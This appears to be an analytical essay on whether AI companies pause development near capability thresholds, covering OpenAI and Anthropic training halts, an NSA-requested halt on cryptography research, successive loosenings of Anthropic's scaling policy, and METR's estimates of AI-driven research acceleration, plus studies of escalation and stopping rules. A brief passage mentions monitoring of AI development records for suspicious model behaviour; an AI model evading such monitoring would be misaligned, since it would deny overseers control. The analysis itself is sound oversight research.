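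Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the policy will fail because foreign companies can do the research that American ones can't. A halt could also leave weaknesses for others to find. The case for stopping is that a method for breaking widely used encryption would do enormous damage if someone stole it before everyone had switched to stronger encryption. The companies can't easily judge that risk alone, because an intelligence agency may know more about who is trying to steal from them.

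The cryptographers' halt may last longer than requested, as it did for the flu researchers who agreed to pause for 60 days and waited a year. The cryptographers may also have given up much more than they expected. By December 7 the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any significant finding, though Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements.

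### What work carried on

OpenAI said in its newsletter in August that its slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Its researchers seem to have stayed busy, since the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level in mid-August since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

That record is less damning than it looks, because a team could run many small experiments while its largest run was on hold, and OpenAI said some of its smaller training runs were for checking its safeguards. Still, the record fits the AI Futures Project's assumption that research continues while a big run waits, even though the figure comes from a different company.

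OpenAI's September halt covered more than Anthropic's delay or the NSA's request. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and when it restarted on October 1, it also resumed using them internally. The halt would have interrupted researchers' daily work, while Anthropic only postponed the pretraining of its next model, which does not. The NSA's request concerned one subject, and the companies could continue almost everything else.

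Companies have good reasons not to stop everything. Safety research needs capable models too, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to its more secure systems. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in September that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against dangers from other AI. He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

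A team with other work to do will probably also resist a pause less. The molecular biologists who stopped some experiments in 1974 had plenty of others they could do. But the more work a pause allows, the less it delays the development that made it necessary, so a narrow pause can be easy to obey and still add little safety.

### Which pauses came near a result

The stops fell at different stages of the work:

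| Stage | What stopped | Who asked or decided | How near a result | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Anthropic's next pretraining run | Anthropic | Run not begun | At least six weeks |
| Before a run | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | Run not begun | Still on hold on August 18 |
| During work | OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | OpenAI | Unclear | Two weeks |
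| During work | OpenAI's training, testing and internal use, September | OpenAI | Unclear | About 6 to 11 days |
| During work | Cryptography research | NSA | Companies thought success was plausible | Since October at Anthropic and November at Google, reportedly |
| At release | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | About a month or less from launch | October launch cancelled |

If being close to a result makes stopping harder, companies should accept longer pauses before a run than during one. Anthropic's delay fits this prediction, since it is longer than either of OpenAI's pauses in training. But these are only three pauses at two companies, and each company needed time for different repairs. Anthropic also set out to meet a higher standard, while OpenAI in September was fixing a known failure.

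OpenAI's pauses in training could have been a good test of whether teams close to a breakthrough are less willing to stop, but in August the company did not say how far along its runs were. A team with two days left might have argued against stopping much harder than a team with two months left. The record includes the company's decision to stop but not any argument that came before it.

The cryptography halt is the best test of whether AI companies obey a request to stop when their researchers are near a result. The researchers believed that a breakthrough was plausible, the request came from outside, and no public disaster had forced the companies to act. The people who wanted the result don't seem to have had the final say. In this respect the halt resembles the closure of LEP, whose physicists complained bitterly but couldn't run the collider without CERN's management. According to Reuters,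 the AI companies obeyed while their researchers complained.

The comparison with CERN is imperfect because CERN could see whether its collider was running. Axios notes that AI companies secure and police themselves, so the NSA may have to rely on what they tell it. The halt's scope is also unclear. A company that stops work on encryption can keep improving its models' general mathematical ability, which could bring the same breakthrough closer without anyone breaking the agreement.

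It is also unclear how quickly the companies obeyed. Anthropic apparently stopped in October and Google in November. If the NSA asked both at the same time, Google took weeks longer to comply. If it asked Google later, perhaps because Google had made less progress, there may have been no delay. The dates of the requests would help settle this, but they don't seem to be public.

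## What has become of the pause conditions that labs wrote down?

Anthropic kept its original pause condition for 29 months. As Williams and Freund describe it, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and, for each one, a required set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. At the time, its models were essentially chat programs, and the higher levels were a long way off.

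### Changes up to 2025

The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, kept the pause rule but changed what led up to it. Originally, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have automatically required stricter safeguards. The new version called only for more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that this ability didn't justify the stricter safeguards at the level first considered. The company also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead had to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, so doubt would count against continuing.

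Two other changes relaxed rules that Anthropic had just failed to meet in full. One rule required testing every three months, and Anthropic had overrun that interval by three days. The other required tests that would give warning before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold margin in effective computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that margin. It replaced this requirement with informal estimates, on the grounds that nobody could yet set such a margin precisely.

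In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for weapons development by states and split its threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. Less than eight weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. The promise would have required Anthropic to define the tests for ASL-4 by then.

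Another revision, on May 14, 2025, eight days before that release, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger from weapons-related abilities came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It said these people were more likely to get such a model by bypassing its safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees would be capable of a theft. This argument may well be right, but it would have applied equally seven months earlier, when Anthropic rewrote the same standard.

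Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the central rule, still describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

### What calls for a delay now

Version 3.0 replaced that rule on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to following the second list alone. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. Whether it requires a delay depends on Anthropic's rivals:

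| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The argument, or the loss of a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models clearly have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good overall | Catching up |
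| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No delay required |

"Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would therefore not be enough to require a delay, although Anthropic plans to keep ASL-3 protections on such models. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table doesn't cover.

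The most likely situation in a race falls between the first two rows. If a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or can't be assessed, neither row requires a delay. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. These clauses require a delay only when the evidence about rivals is clear, whereas OpenAI's automatic alarms stop work when staff are unsure.

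The first promise can also expire before the safeguards are ready. Suppose a company is four months ahead and needs six months to make its model secure. If it stops while its rival continues, it will lose its lead within four months and may then resume without the safeguards.

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, are usually told afterwards. But both must approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. The two officials also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

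Two kinds of public document have replaced much of the old rule. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must explain why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic grades in public but doesn't treat as hard commitments, so missing one doesn't oblige anyone to halt a training run. Such goals can still lead to safety work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding holes in its safeguards on October 6, 2026, almost three months early.

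### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial could provide better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time one finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

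These reasons rested on the argument that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but called it likely enough to prepare for.

Critics objected that Anthropic staff had described the old policy as binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. On this view, the policy was supposed to be a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it difficult or impossible to go back on a decision. Such a device is of little use if the company can remove it shortly before it takes effect.

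Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

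Karnofsky is right about the text, but this only partly answers the critics. Someone who heard from staff that the policy was binding had little reason to look for the exception. The exception also concerned rivals, whereas Anthropic's reasons for retreating included ambiguous tests and slow governments. In Anthropic's defence, it considered keeping the appearance of a firm rule by defining the higher levels so loosely that any company could meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Because Anthropic retreated openly, outsiders at least know that they can't count on a pause.

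### Other companies' promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise is voluntary, has no exception for what rivals do, and lets each company set its own thresholds. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with the promise.

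OpenAI's written promise to halt development at the Critical level was firmer. But the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework also let OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly what it was doing. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was vaguer, and the company warned in it that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies could therefore loosen their commitments if a rival was less careful.

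### How Anthropic reached its AI research threshold

The threshold for automated AI research matters most under the current policy because the required delays depend on it. Anthropic has reworded it twice since February 2026. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant doubling the pace of overall progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity.

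The two readings are far apart. In the policy's own example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes a ninefold improvement together. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. In that model, twice the labour speeds up progress in algorithms by the square root of two, or about 1.4 times. Algorithms would then improve about 4.7-fold in a year instead of threefold, and the total would be

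3 × 4.7 ≈ 14

Fourteenfold is far less than 81-fold, and only about 1.2 times the normal pace. Anthropic called the April change a clarification, which is fair, because the February wording also reads more naturally as overall progress. But the other reading would have made the threshold much easier to reach.

The July change excluded cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown. If AI progress would otherwise have fallen to half its old pace, tools that restored the old pace would have doubled it, but progress would be no faster than before. The threshold now requires Anthropic to observe or expect double the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's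 researchers at a competitive cost would also reach the threshold.

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had already found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The staff survey behind that conclusion was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later.

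The public version of the next report, in August, stated that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Nobody can measure research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, so the public wording was defensible, but it made the company sound further from the threshold than it was.

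In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 15 models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

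METR's broader assessment came out the same day, November 5. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster.

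In the paperwork for selling its shares, Anthropic warned investors on October 26 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened once and that it might be about to reach the threshold. *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing from Ghosts in the Machine, reported that the same filing raised the possibility of rewriting the policy. On November 10 Anthropic announced, again in the share-sale paperwork, that it had reached the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

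At the threshold, the policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behavior, and systematic tests of the models' alignment. It also requires outside review of the Risk Reports but does not automatically require a pause. The delay clauses concern a highly capable model, and Anthropic said the day before the filing that its newest released model had probably not reached the threshold, so it is unclear whether any of those clauses applies. The filing says the company is still "evaluating the implications". The policy doesn't seem to have required the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced 20 days after the filing.

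Anthropic's admission is some evidence against the idea that companies near a threshold will always find a reason to deny it. But the admission had much smaller consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy.

### Was a model close each time?

If nearness weakens pause conditions, companies should loosen them when a model is about to reach the threshold concerned. Five of Anthropic's revisions loosened or narrowed something important:

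| Date | What Anthropic loosened or narrowed | What was near |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Self-copying as a trigger for safeguards, and the testing interval | Unclear |
| March 2025 | The promise to define the next level's tests in advance | First ASL-3 model, less than eight weeks away |
| May 2025 | Security against sophisticated insiders | The same model, eight days away |
| February 2026 | The general pause rule | AI research threshold, increasingly hard to rule out |
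| July 2026 | The definition of the AI research threshold | The same threshold, plausibly crossed by July 15 |

Four of the five fit. February 2026 is the strongest example, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had written that it was finding it harder to rule out the threshold. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic also said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", so nearness was part of its stated reason for acting when it did.

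The dates are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a company releases six important models a year. About 48 days of the year then fall within eight days before a release, so a revision on a random date has a 13% chance of landing on one of them. Anthropic revised its policy eight times, and the chance that at least one revision would do so is

1 − 0.87⁸ ≈ 0.67

A single eight-day gap could easily be a coincidence. People also learn most about a threshold as they get close to it, so honest corrections would be concentrated near it too.

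Honest corrections to a rule should sometimes make it stricter, and a few of Anthropic's did. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it made its threshold for new biological weapons stricter in one way and looser in another. The threshold now covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, rather than only far more destructive ones, but a model must also be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Still, the changes that clearly added duties mostly added review and reporting, while several others removed duties that could have delayed a model. This pattern fits reluctance to stop better than it fits neutral learning, though eight revisions at one company are a small sample.

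### Competition, measurement and missing laws

Competition best explains the form of the new delay clauses. A company that only wanted to finish its next model could have dropped the pause rule without mentioning rivals, but Anthropic made the remaining delays depend on what rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone and will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. The training delay in November partly contradicts the first claim. Competition explains the timing less well. Anthropic already had rivals when it wrote the pause rule in 2023, and in February 2026 it said the race it feared had not yet forced it to act.

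Poor measurement explains the rewording of the AI research threshold well. METR's own range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values on both sides of the limit of two, so it can't settle whether the limit has been crossed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. But poor measurement can't explain the May 2025 change, which concerned who might steal a model rather than how to test one. Uncertainty also doesn't have to lead to a looser rule. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards, at what it called reasonable cost, when it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. It rewrote the policy when the safeguards for the next levels looked extremely expensive or impossible, so the cost of complying probably mattered more than the uncertainty.

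The lack of regulation explains why Anthropic gave up on meeting the highest levels alone. It had hoped governments would help by the time models became that dangerous. Laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks but don't stop them from publishing weaker ones. Governments hadn't required pauses in 2023 either, though, so the lack of regulation better explains why Anthropic gradually lost hope than why it gave up when it did.

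Anthropic can say that, since writing the pause rule, it has learned that its thresholds were ambiguous and that governments were slow. The danger of pausing alone was not new, since Karnofsky says the earlier policy already allowed for it. It is harder to see what the company had learned by the time of the May 2025 change. Internal drafts could help show how much closeness to release explains that change. It would explain very little if staff had proposed dropping the insider requirement months before Claude Opus 4 had a release date, but a good deal if the proposal first appeared when the security team realised it couldn't meet the standard in time.

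## Which remedies for escalation have been tested?

Anthropic's original pause rule did not last, but researchers have tested other ways to make people stop, mostly in studies of failing investments and products. Some leave the decision with the person who wants to continue, while others give it to someone else.

### Plans and penalties

The easiest remedy to use is a sentence that people repeat to themselves beforehand. In *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) tested this on 183 people at the University of Hamburg. Participants chose one of three strategies for a general knowledge test and explained their choice in writing, which tends to make people reluctant to give it up. One group then made an if-then plan to switch strategy if they got disappointing feedback. A second group planned to think about how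 things had been going, a third only resolved to work with the best strategy, and a fourth made no resolution.

The researchers rigged the results. Everybody got a mediocre score for the first half of the test, but they saw it only after a second half in which they had apparently done much better or much worse. They could then keep their strategy or switch:

| | Switched after recent decline | Switched after recent improvement |
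|---|---|---|
| No resolution | 39% | 32% |
| Resolved to use the best strategy | 39% | 36% |
| Planned to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Planned to think it over | 70% | 35% |

A team close to a breakthrough probably belongs in the right-hand column, since its latest results are likely to be its best. In that column, people who had planned to think over their strategy switched about as rarely as people with no plan. Their choice may have been sensible, because better results are a reason to keep a strategy. When a team is working near a capability threshold, though, better results can be the reason to stop, and a team that has only promised to review the situation could be reassured by those results.

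Each figure in the table comes from just 22 to 24 people. They also lost nothing by switching and could carry on with the test, so switching was much easier than halting a project.

A second experiment, with 48 people, tested the plans under time pressure. Participants imagined arriving late on their commute to a new job, then rated how likely they were to change their way of travelling. On a seven-point scale, those who had planned to switch averaged 6.67 when they had 5.5 seconds to answer and 4.50 when they had no limit. Those who had planned to think it over averaged 4.08 and 4.58. A firm plan may therefore help a team that has 30 minutes to answer one of OpenAI's alarms more than a head of training who has two days to argue. But every participant had a plan, so the experiment can't show that either plan was better than none.

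People who plan to switch also assume they know in advance what the right response will be. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, 2017) suggests that people who expect circumstances to change unpredictably may do better to plan to deliberate carefully instead. That seems reasonable for research, but Henderson and colleagues' results show that good news can easily lead people who deliberate to carry on.

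Unlike an if-then plan, a stronger commitment device penalizes people for breaking it. In a trial in the Philippines, the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who got the offer, including those who declined it, were about three percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who didn't get it. If the whole effect came from those who signed up, the account raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.11). The penalty seems to have worked well for the few who wanted it, but it is not much help with a company that doesn't want to sign up.

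### Budgets

Most projects already have a budget, and Heath found that treating it as a limit can make people stop too early. Suppose a project has spent its full budget of $10 million, and spending another $1 million would certainly bring in $3 million. Continuing would produce a net gain of $2 million, but someone who held to the budget would stop. Past spending would then distort the decision in the opposite direction from the sunk-cost effect.

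A budget is also a poor trigger for a safety stop because it tracks spending rather than danger, so it would let a dangerous project finish if it was cheap and halt a safe one that cost too much. A training run two days from its end may be well within budget, since the company has already paid for the chips.

### Stop rules and minimum targets

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran experiments with senior executives, who showed a strong bias towards keeping failing new products. Two of the five decision aids they tested did little to reduce this bias. One gave executives better information, and the other asked them to commit at launch to their own stop rules, which specify the result that should end a project.

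Other evidence is more favorable to rules. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation strategies*, compared several techniques and found that setting minimum targets, with a required change of policy if they were missed, was among the three most effective. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, also cites the 1997 study by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin as evidence that a stop rule can work. These findings are compatible with the less favorable ones if people take a rule more seriously when somebody else has set it.

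Liang's own experiments found that a rule made things worse in one situation. In the first experiment, 128 business students read about a maker of car valves. Some decided whether to launch a new product and later whether to keep it, while others took over a product somebody else had launched. Half the students were told that the product needed a market share of at least 25%. After two years its share had slipped to 23.75%, just below that minimum.

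In the second experiment, with 129 students, the product described was much weaker. Its share was 9.5%, and under the rule the company should end the project if the share fell below 10%.

| Student's role and product's market share | Continued, with a stop rule | Continued, without a stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| Launched it, 23.75% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Took it over, 23.75% | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| Launched it, 9.5% | 65% | 60% |
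| Took it over, 9.5% | 56% | 25% |

In every row, students with a rule that told them to stop were more likely to continue. The difference was statistically significant only among those who had taken over the product. In the second experiment, where the rule was explicit, 60% of the students with the rule still broke it.

Liang thinks the minimum became a goal in its own right, and that students who were close wanted to reach it. Lee (2013), in *An Investigation of the Relationships between Goals and Software Project Escalation*, similarly treats budgets and schedules as goals that may affect whether people persist. A simpler explanation for Liang's result is that a minimum of 25% suggests the company would be content with 25%, which makes 23.75% look like a small disappointment. Students without the rule could only compare the product with the company's original, higher hopes. Liang would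 have needed a group whose product fell far below the minimum to separate the two explanations, and neither experiment had one.

In both experiments, students were close to the limit set by the rule, which is different from being close to the end of a project. An AI team can be close to either. If its policy requires safeguards to block 95% of attacks and its safeguards block 94%, the team may assume it can fix the shortfall as it continues. Pilots made a similar judgement when they landed from approaches they thought they could still correct.

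Companies may rarely use stop rules. Liang cites a 2014 study by Sarangee and colleagues in which no product team reported using one to prevent escalation.

### A new decision-maker

Someone who didn't start a project doesn't need to defend the decision to start it. In Liang's experiments, students who had taken over a product and had no stop rule were about half as likely to continue it as students who had launched it.

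In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. When senior managers left, banks were more likely to set money aside for losses on problem loans and to write off bad ones. Their replacements apparently found it easier to admit the losses.

The pattern probably doesn't come from old managers losing their jobs over bad loans, since loan losses and write-offs did not predict departures. New managers may have been acting in their own interest, which is harder to rule out. A manager who writes off the loans in the first year can blame a predecessor, and later years will look better by comparison. If so, a change of manager still gets bad loans written off, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a promising project that had become dangerous.

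Dunegan found conditional support, in a working organisation, for separating the first decision from later ones. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt also tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation when they tried to replicate Staw's experiment in 2022, and their results were mixed. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) question whether a new person is needed in projects that give managers an option to continue or stop at a later stage, and they describe their results as counterintuitive.

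A more serious problem for a team near a breakthrough is that, according to Liang, Conlon and Garland's 1993 research found the completion effect whether or not people were responsible for the project. A new head of training would have no need to defend the run, but would still see that the model was two days from finished.

### Judging how people decide

Managers may hold on to a failing project because they expect to be punished when it fails. Simonson and Staw's other two successful techniques addressed this fear. One was to make a bad outcome less threatening, and the other was to judge people by how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Under the second, a manager who carefully weighed the evidence and stopped would get credit even if the project might have succeeded.

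Accountability for results can make escalation worse. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, people put the most into a failing policy when they had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board.

The evidence for judging the process has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a replication record, lists one attempt to repeat the 1992 findings on accountability, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and classes it as failed. Their first experiment stayed as close to the original as possible, and their second used more participants and a stronger form of accountability. Neither found an effect. These experiments did not test minimum targets, so they do not contradict that part of the 1992 study. Dunegan's field test found no support for a remedy that resembles the other technique, reducing the risk of project failure.

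Judging the process could still be a fair way to treat staff, but there is little reason to expect it to make them stop.

### Monitoring committees in clinical trials

In the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger, the regulator depended on the research team to report bad reactions. Many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee to watch the results, usually a few doctors and at least one statistician, none of whom has a stake in the treatment.

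A separate statistician, who knows which patients received the treatment, prepares a comparison of the groups. The committee first meets the sponsor, the company or agency paying for the trial, and the investigators who run it to discuss matters such as recruitment, without comparing the treatments. The committee then reviews the comparison in private and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. In most trials the sponsor makes the final decision, but it receives only the advice, not the comparison.

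Committees look at the results several times, and each look is another chance to be misled. If a drug does nothing and a committee checks five times, using the usual 5% standard each time, it will wrongly see an effect at least once in about 14% of trials. A stopping boundary prevents this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published one of the best-known boundaries in 1979. With five equally spaced looks, the difference between the groups at look k must be at least

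2.04 × √(5/k)

standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of a difference that arises by chance.

| Look | Share of the data collected | Standard errors needed to stop | Chance of so large a difference if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chance of a false alarm across all five looks stays at 5%. Under the formula, a trial can stop early only if one group is so far ahead that the final result would still count as significant if the remaining patients showed no difference. As the trial goes on, fewer patients remain who could change the answer, so the boundary gets easier to cross. People in the experiments on completion, by contrast, became less willing to stop as the end approached.

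The boundary mainly guards against declaring success too soon, and a sponsor is usually happy to stop because its drug works. Stopping for harm is closer to the problem AI companies face. Committees generally accept weaker evidence when stopping for harm, since they don't need to prove beyond doubt that a drug is dangerous before taking volunteers off it. They also treat boundaries as guides and can advise stopping before the results cross one.

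In 1989 a US trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats stopped testing two of them early on its committee's advice, even though doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely in the belief that they saved lives. Among patients taking those two, 56 of 730 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo.

### Why the sponsor doesn't see the results

A sponsor that saw promising early figures could change the trial to protect them or tell its investors. Doctors who heard the figures might stop enrolling patients who could get the placebo. In 2015 the drug company Orexigen published confidential interim results in a patent filing while it was still running a trial to check whether its weight-loss drug harmed the heart. A quarter of the way through, 35 patients on the drug had suffered a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, compared with 59 on the placebo, an apparent reduction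 of about 41%.

The difference was about 2.5 standard errors, enough to pass an ordinary significance test, but the O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have required about four at that stage. By the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, so the drug group had done worse in the second quarter of the trial, with 55 events against 43. After the disclosure, the academics leading the trial recommended ending it and the company agreed, so the trial never properly answered its original question.

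Blinding also affects how close a sponsor feels to success. The sponsor knows how many patients remain but can't see whether one more good month would produce a clear result. An AI company would find blinding hard to copy, because the people who train a model have to look at its performance to do their work.

### How often sponsors refuse to stop

There seems to be no published count of how often sponsors or investigators override advice to stop. Statisticians who serve on the committees generally describe open refusal as rare. This is plausible because a sponsor that refused would be acting against the only people who had seen the evidence, and would have to justify itself to regulators and ethics boards. But a sponsor can also delay by asking for another analysis or meeting.

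Sponsors sometimes want to stop sooner than the committee does. The US National Institutes of Health ran a large trial of oestrogen in women who had had a hysterectomy. In early 2004, about a year before the planned end, it stopped the treatment because of an increased risk of stroke, although committee members had disagreed about whether to stop. Having spent years on the trial and being close to finishing it should have made stopping harder, but the agency had no product to sell and already had most of the data it wanted.

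### Which evidence is strongest

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they reduce escalation. Monitoring committees come last, despite decades of use, because nobody has compared similar trials with and without one.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New decision-maker | Nine years of data from 132 banks, plus experiments | Mixed replication, and newcomers also continued when results fell just below a stop rule |
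| Stop rule or minimum target set by someone else | Experiments comparing several remedies | Increased escalation in Liang's experiments |
| If-then plan to switch | Small experiments by one team | Switching cost participants nothing |
| Budget | Heath's experiments | Can stop worthwhile projects, and ignores danger |
| Judging the decision process | One experiment from 1992 | Two later experiments found no effect |
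| Independent monitoring committee | Long use in medical trials | No comparison group |

Making failure less threatening would also rank near the bottom, because only one experiment supports it and a field test found no support for a similar idea. The smoking trial was better designed than most of this research, but it was about a habit rather than a project.

Hardly any of these studies tested a remedy near completion. Liang's students were near a limit and Henderson and colleagues' participants had seen their results improve, but neither experiment varied how much of a project remained. Lee considered project completion, alongside budget and schedule goals, only as possible influences on escalation, not as remedies. Conlon and Garland's result is the most direct evidence, and it counts against the remedy at the top of the table.

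Monitoring committees keep reviewing the results until a trial is almost over. Their members also gain little if the drug succeeds, whereas a new manager who takes over a project usually gets some of the credit for finishing it. Having little to gain may matter more than being new to the project, but no experiment described here separates the two effects.

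## How could a scaling commitment be written to hold near a breakthrough?

An AI company can't keep its researchers from wanting to finish, but long before they are close to a result, it can settle when they have to stop, who decides and how much they lose by stopping.

### Before the run starts

Ullrich says he waited for permission at Christmas, when waiting would only have delayed his work, but carried on in February, when he had clones. A company can likewise make the decision to wait early, by testing before a training run begins. If its current model is close to a capability threshold, the next one will probably cross it, so the company should finish the safeguards before training starts. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run on roughly this principle. Its chief executive has also asked Congress to require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model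 or start using one internally, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

A company can't test a model before it exists, and some abilities may appear unexpectedly during training. It therefore also needs checks during the training run, at points it sets in advance. If it schedules them as it goes along, the team can always ask to postpone the next check until the run is over.

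The company also needs a safety margin because its tests are imprecise. Suppose a policy sets a capability threshold at 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and test scores vary around a model's true ability with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company acts only on scores of 60% or more, it has an even chance of missing a model exactly at the threshold. If it acts at 50%, it misses that model only about 2% of the time, but it gets more false alarms. A model with a true ability of 45% would score at least 50% in about 16% of tests and would almost never reach 60%.

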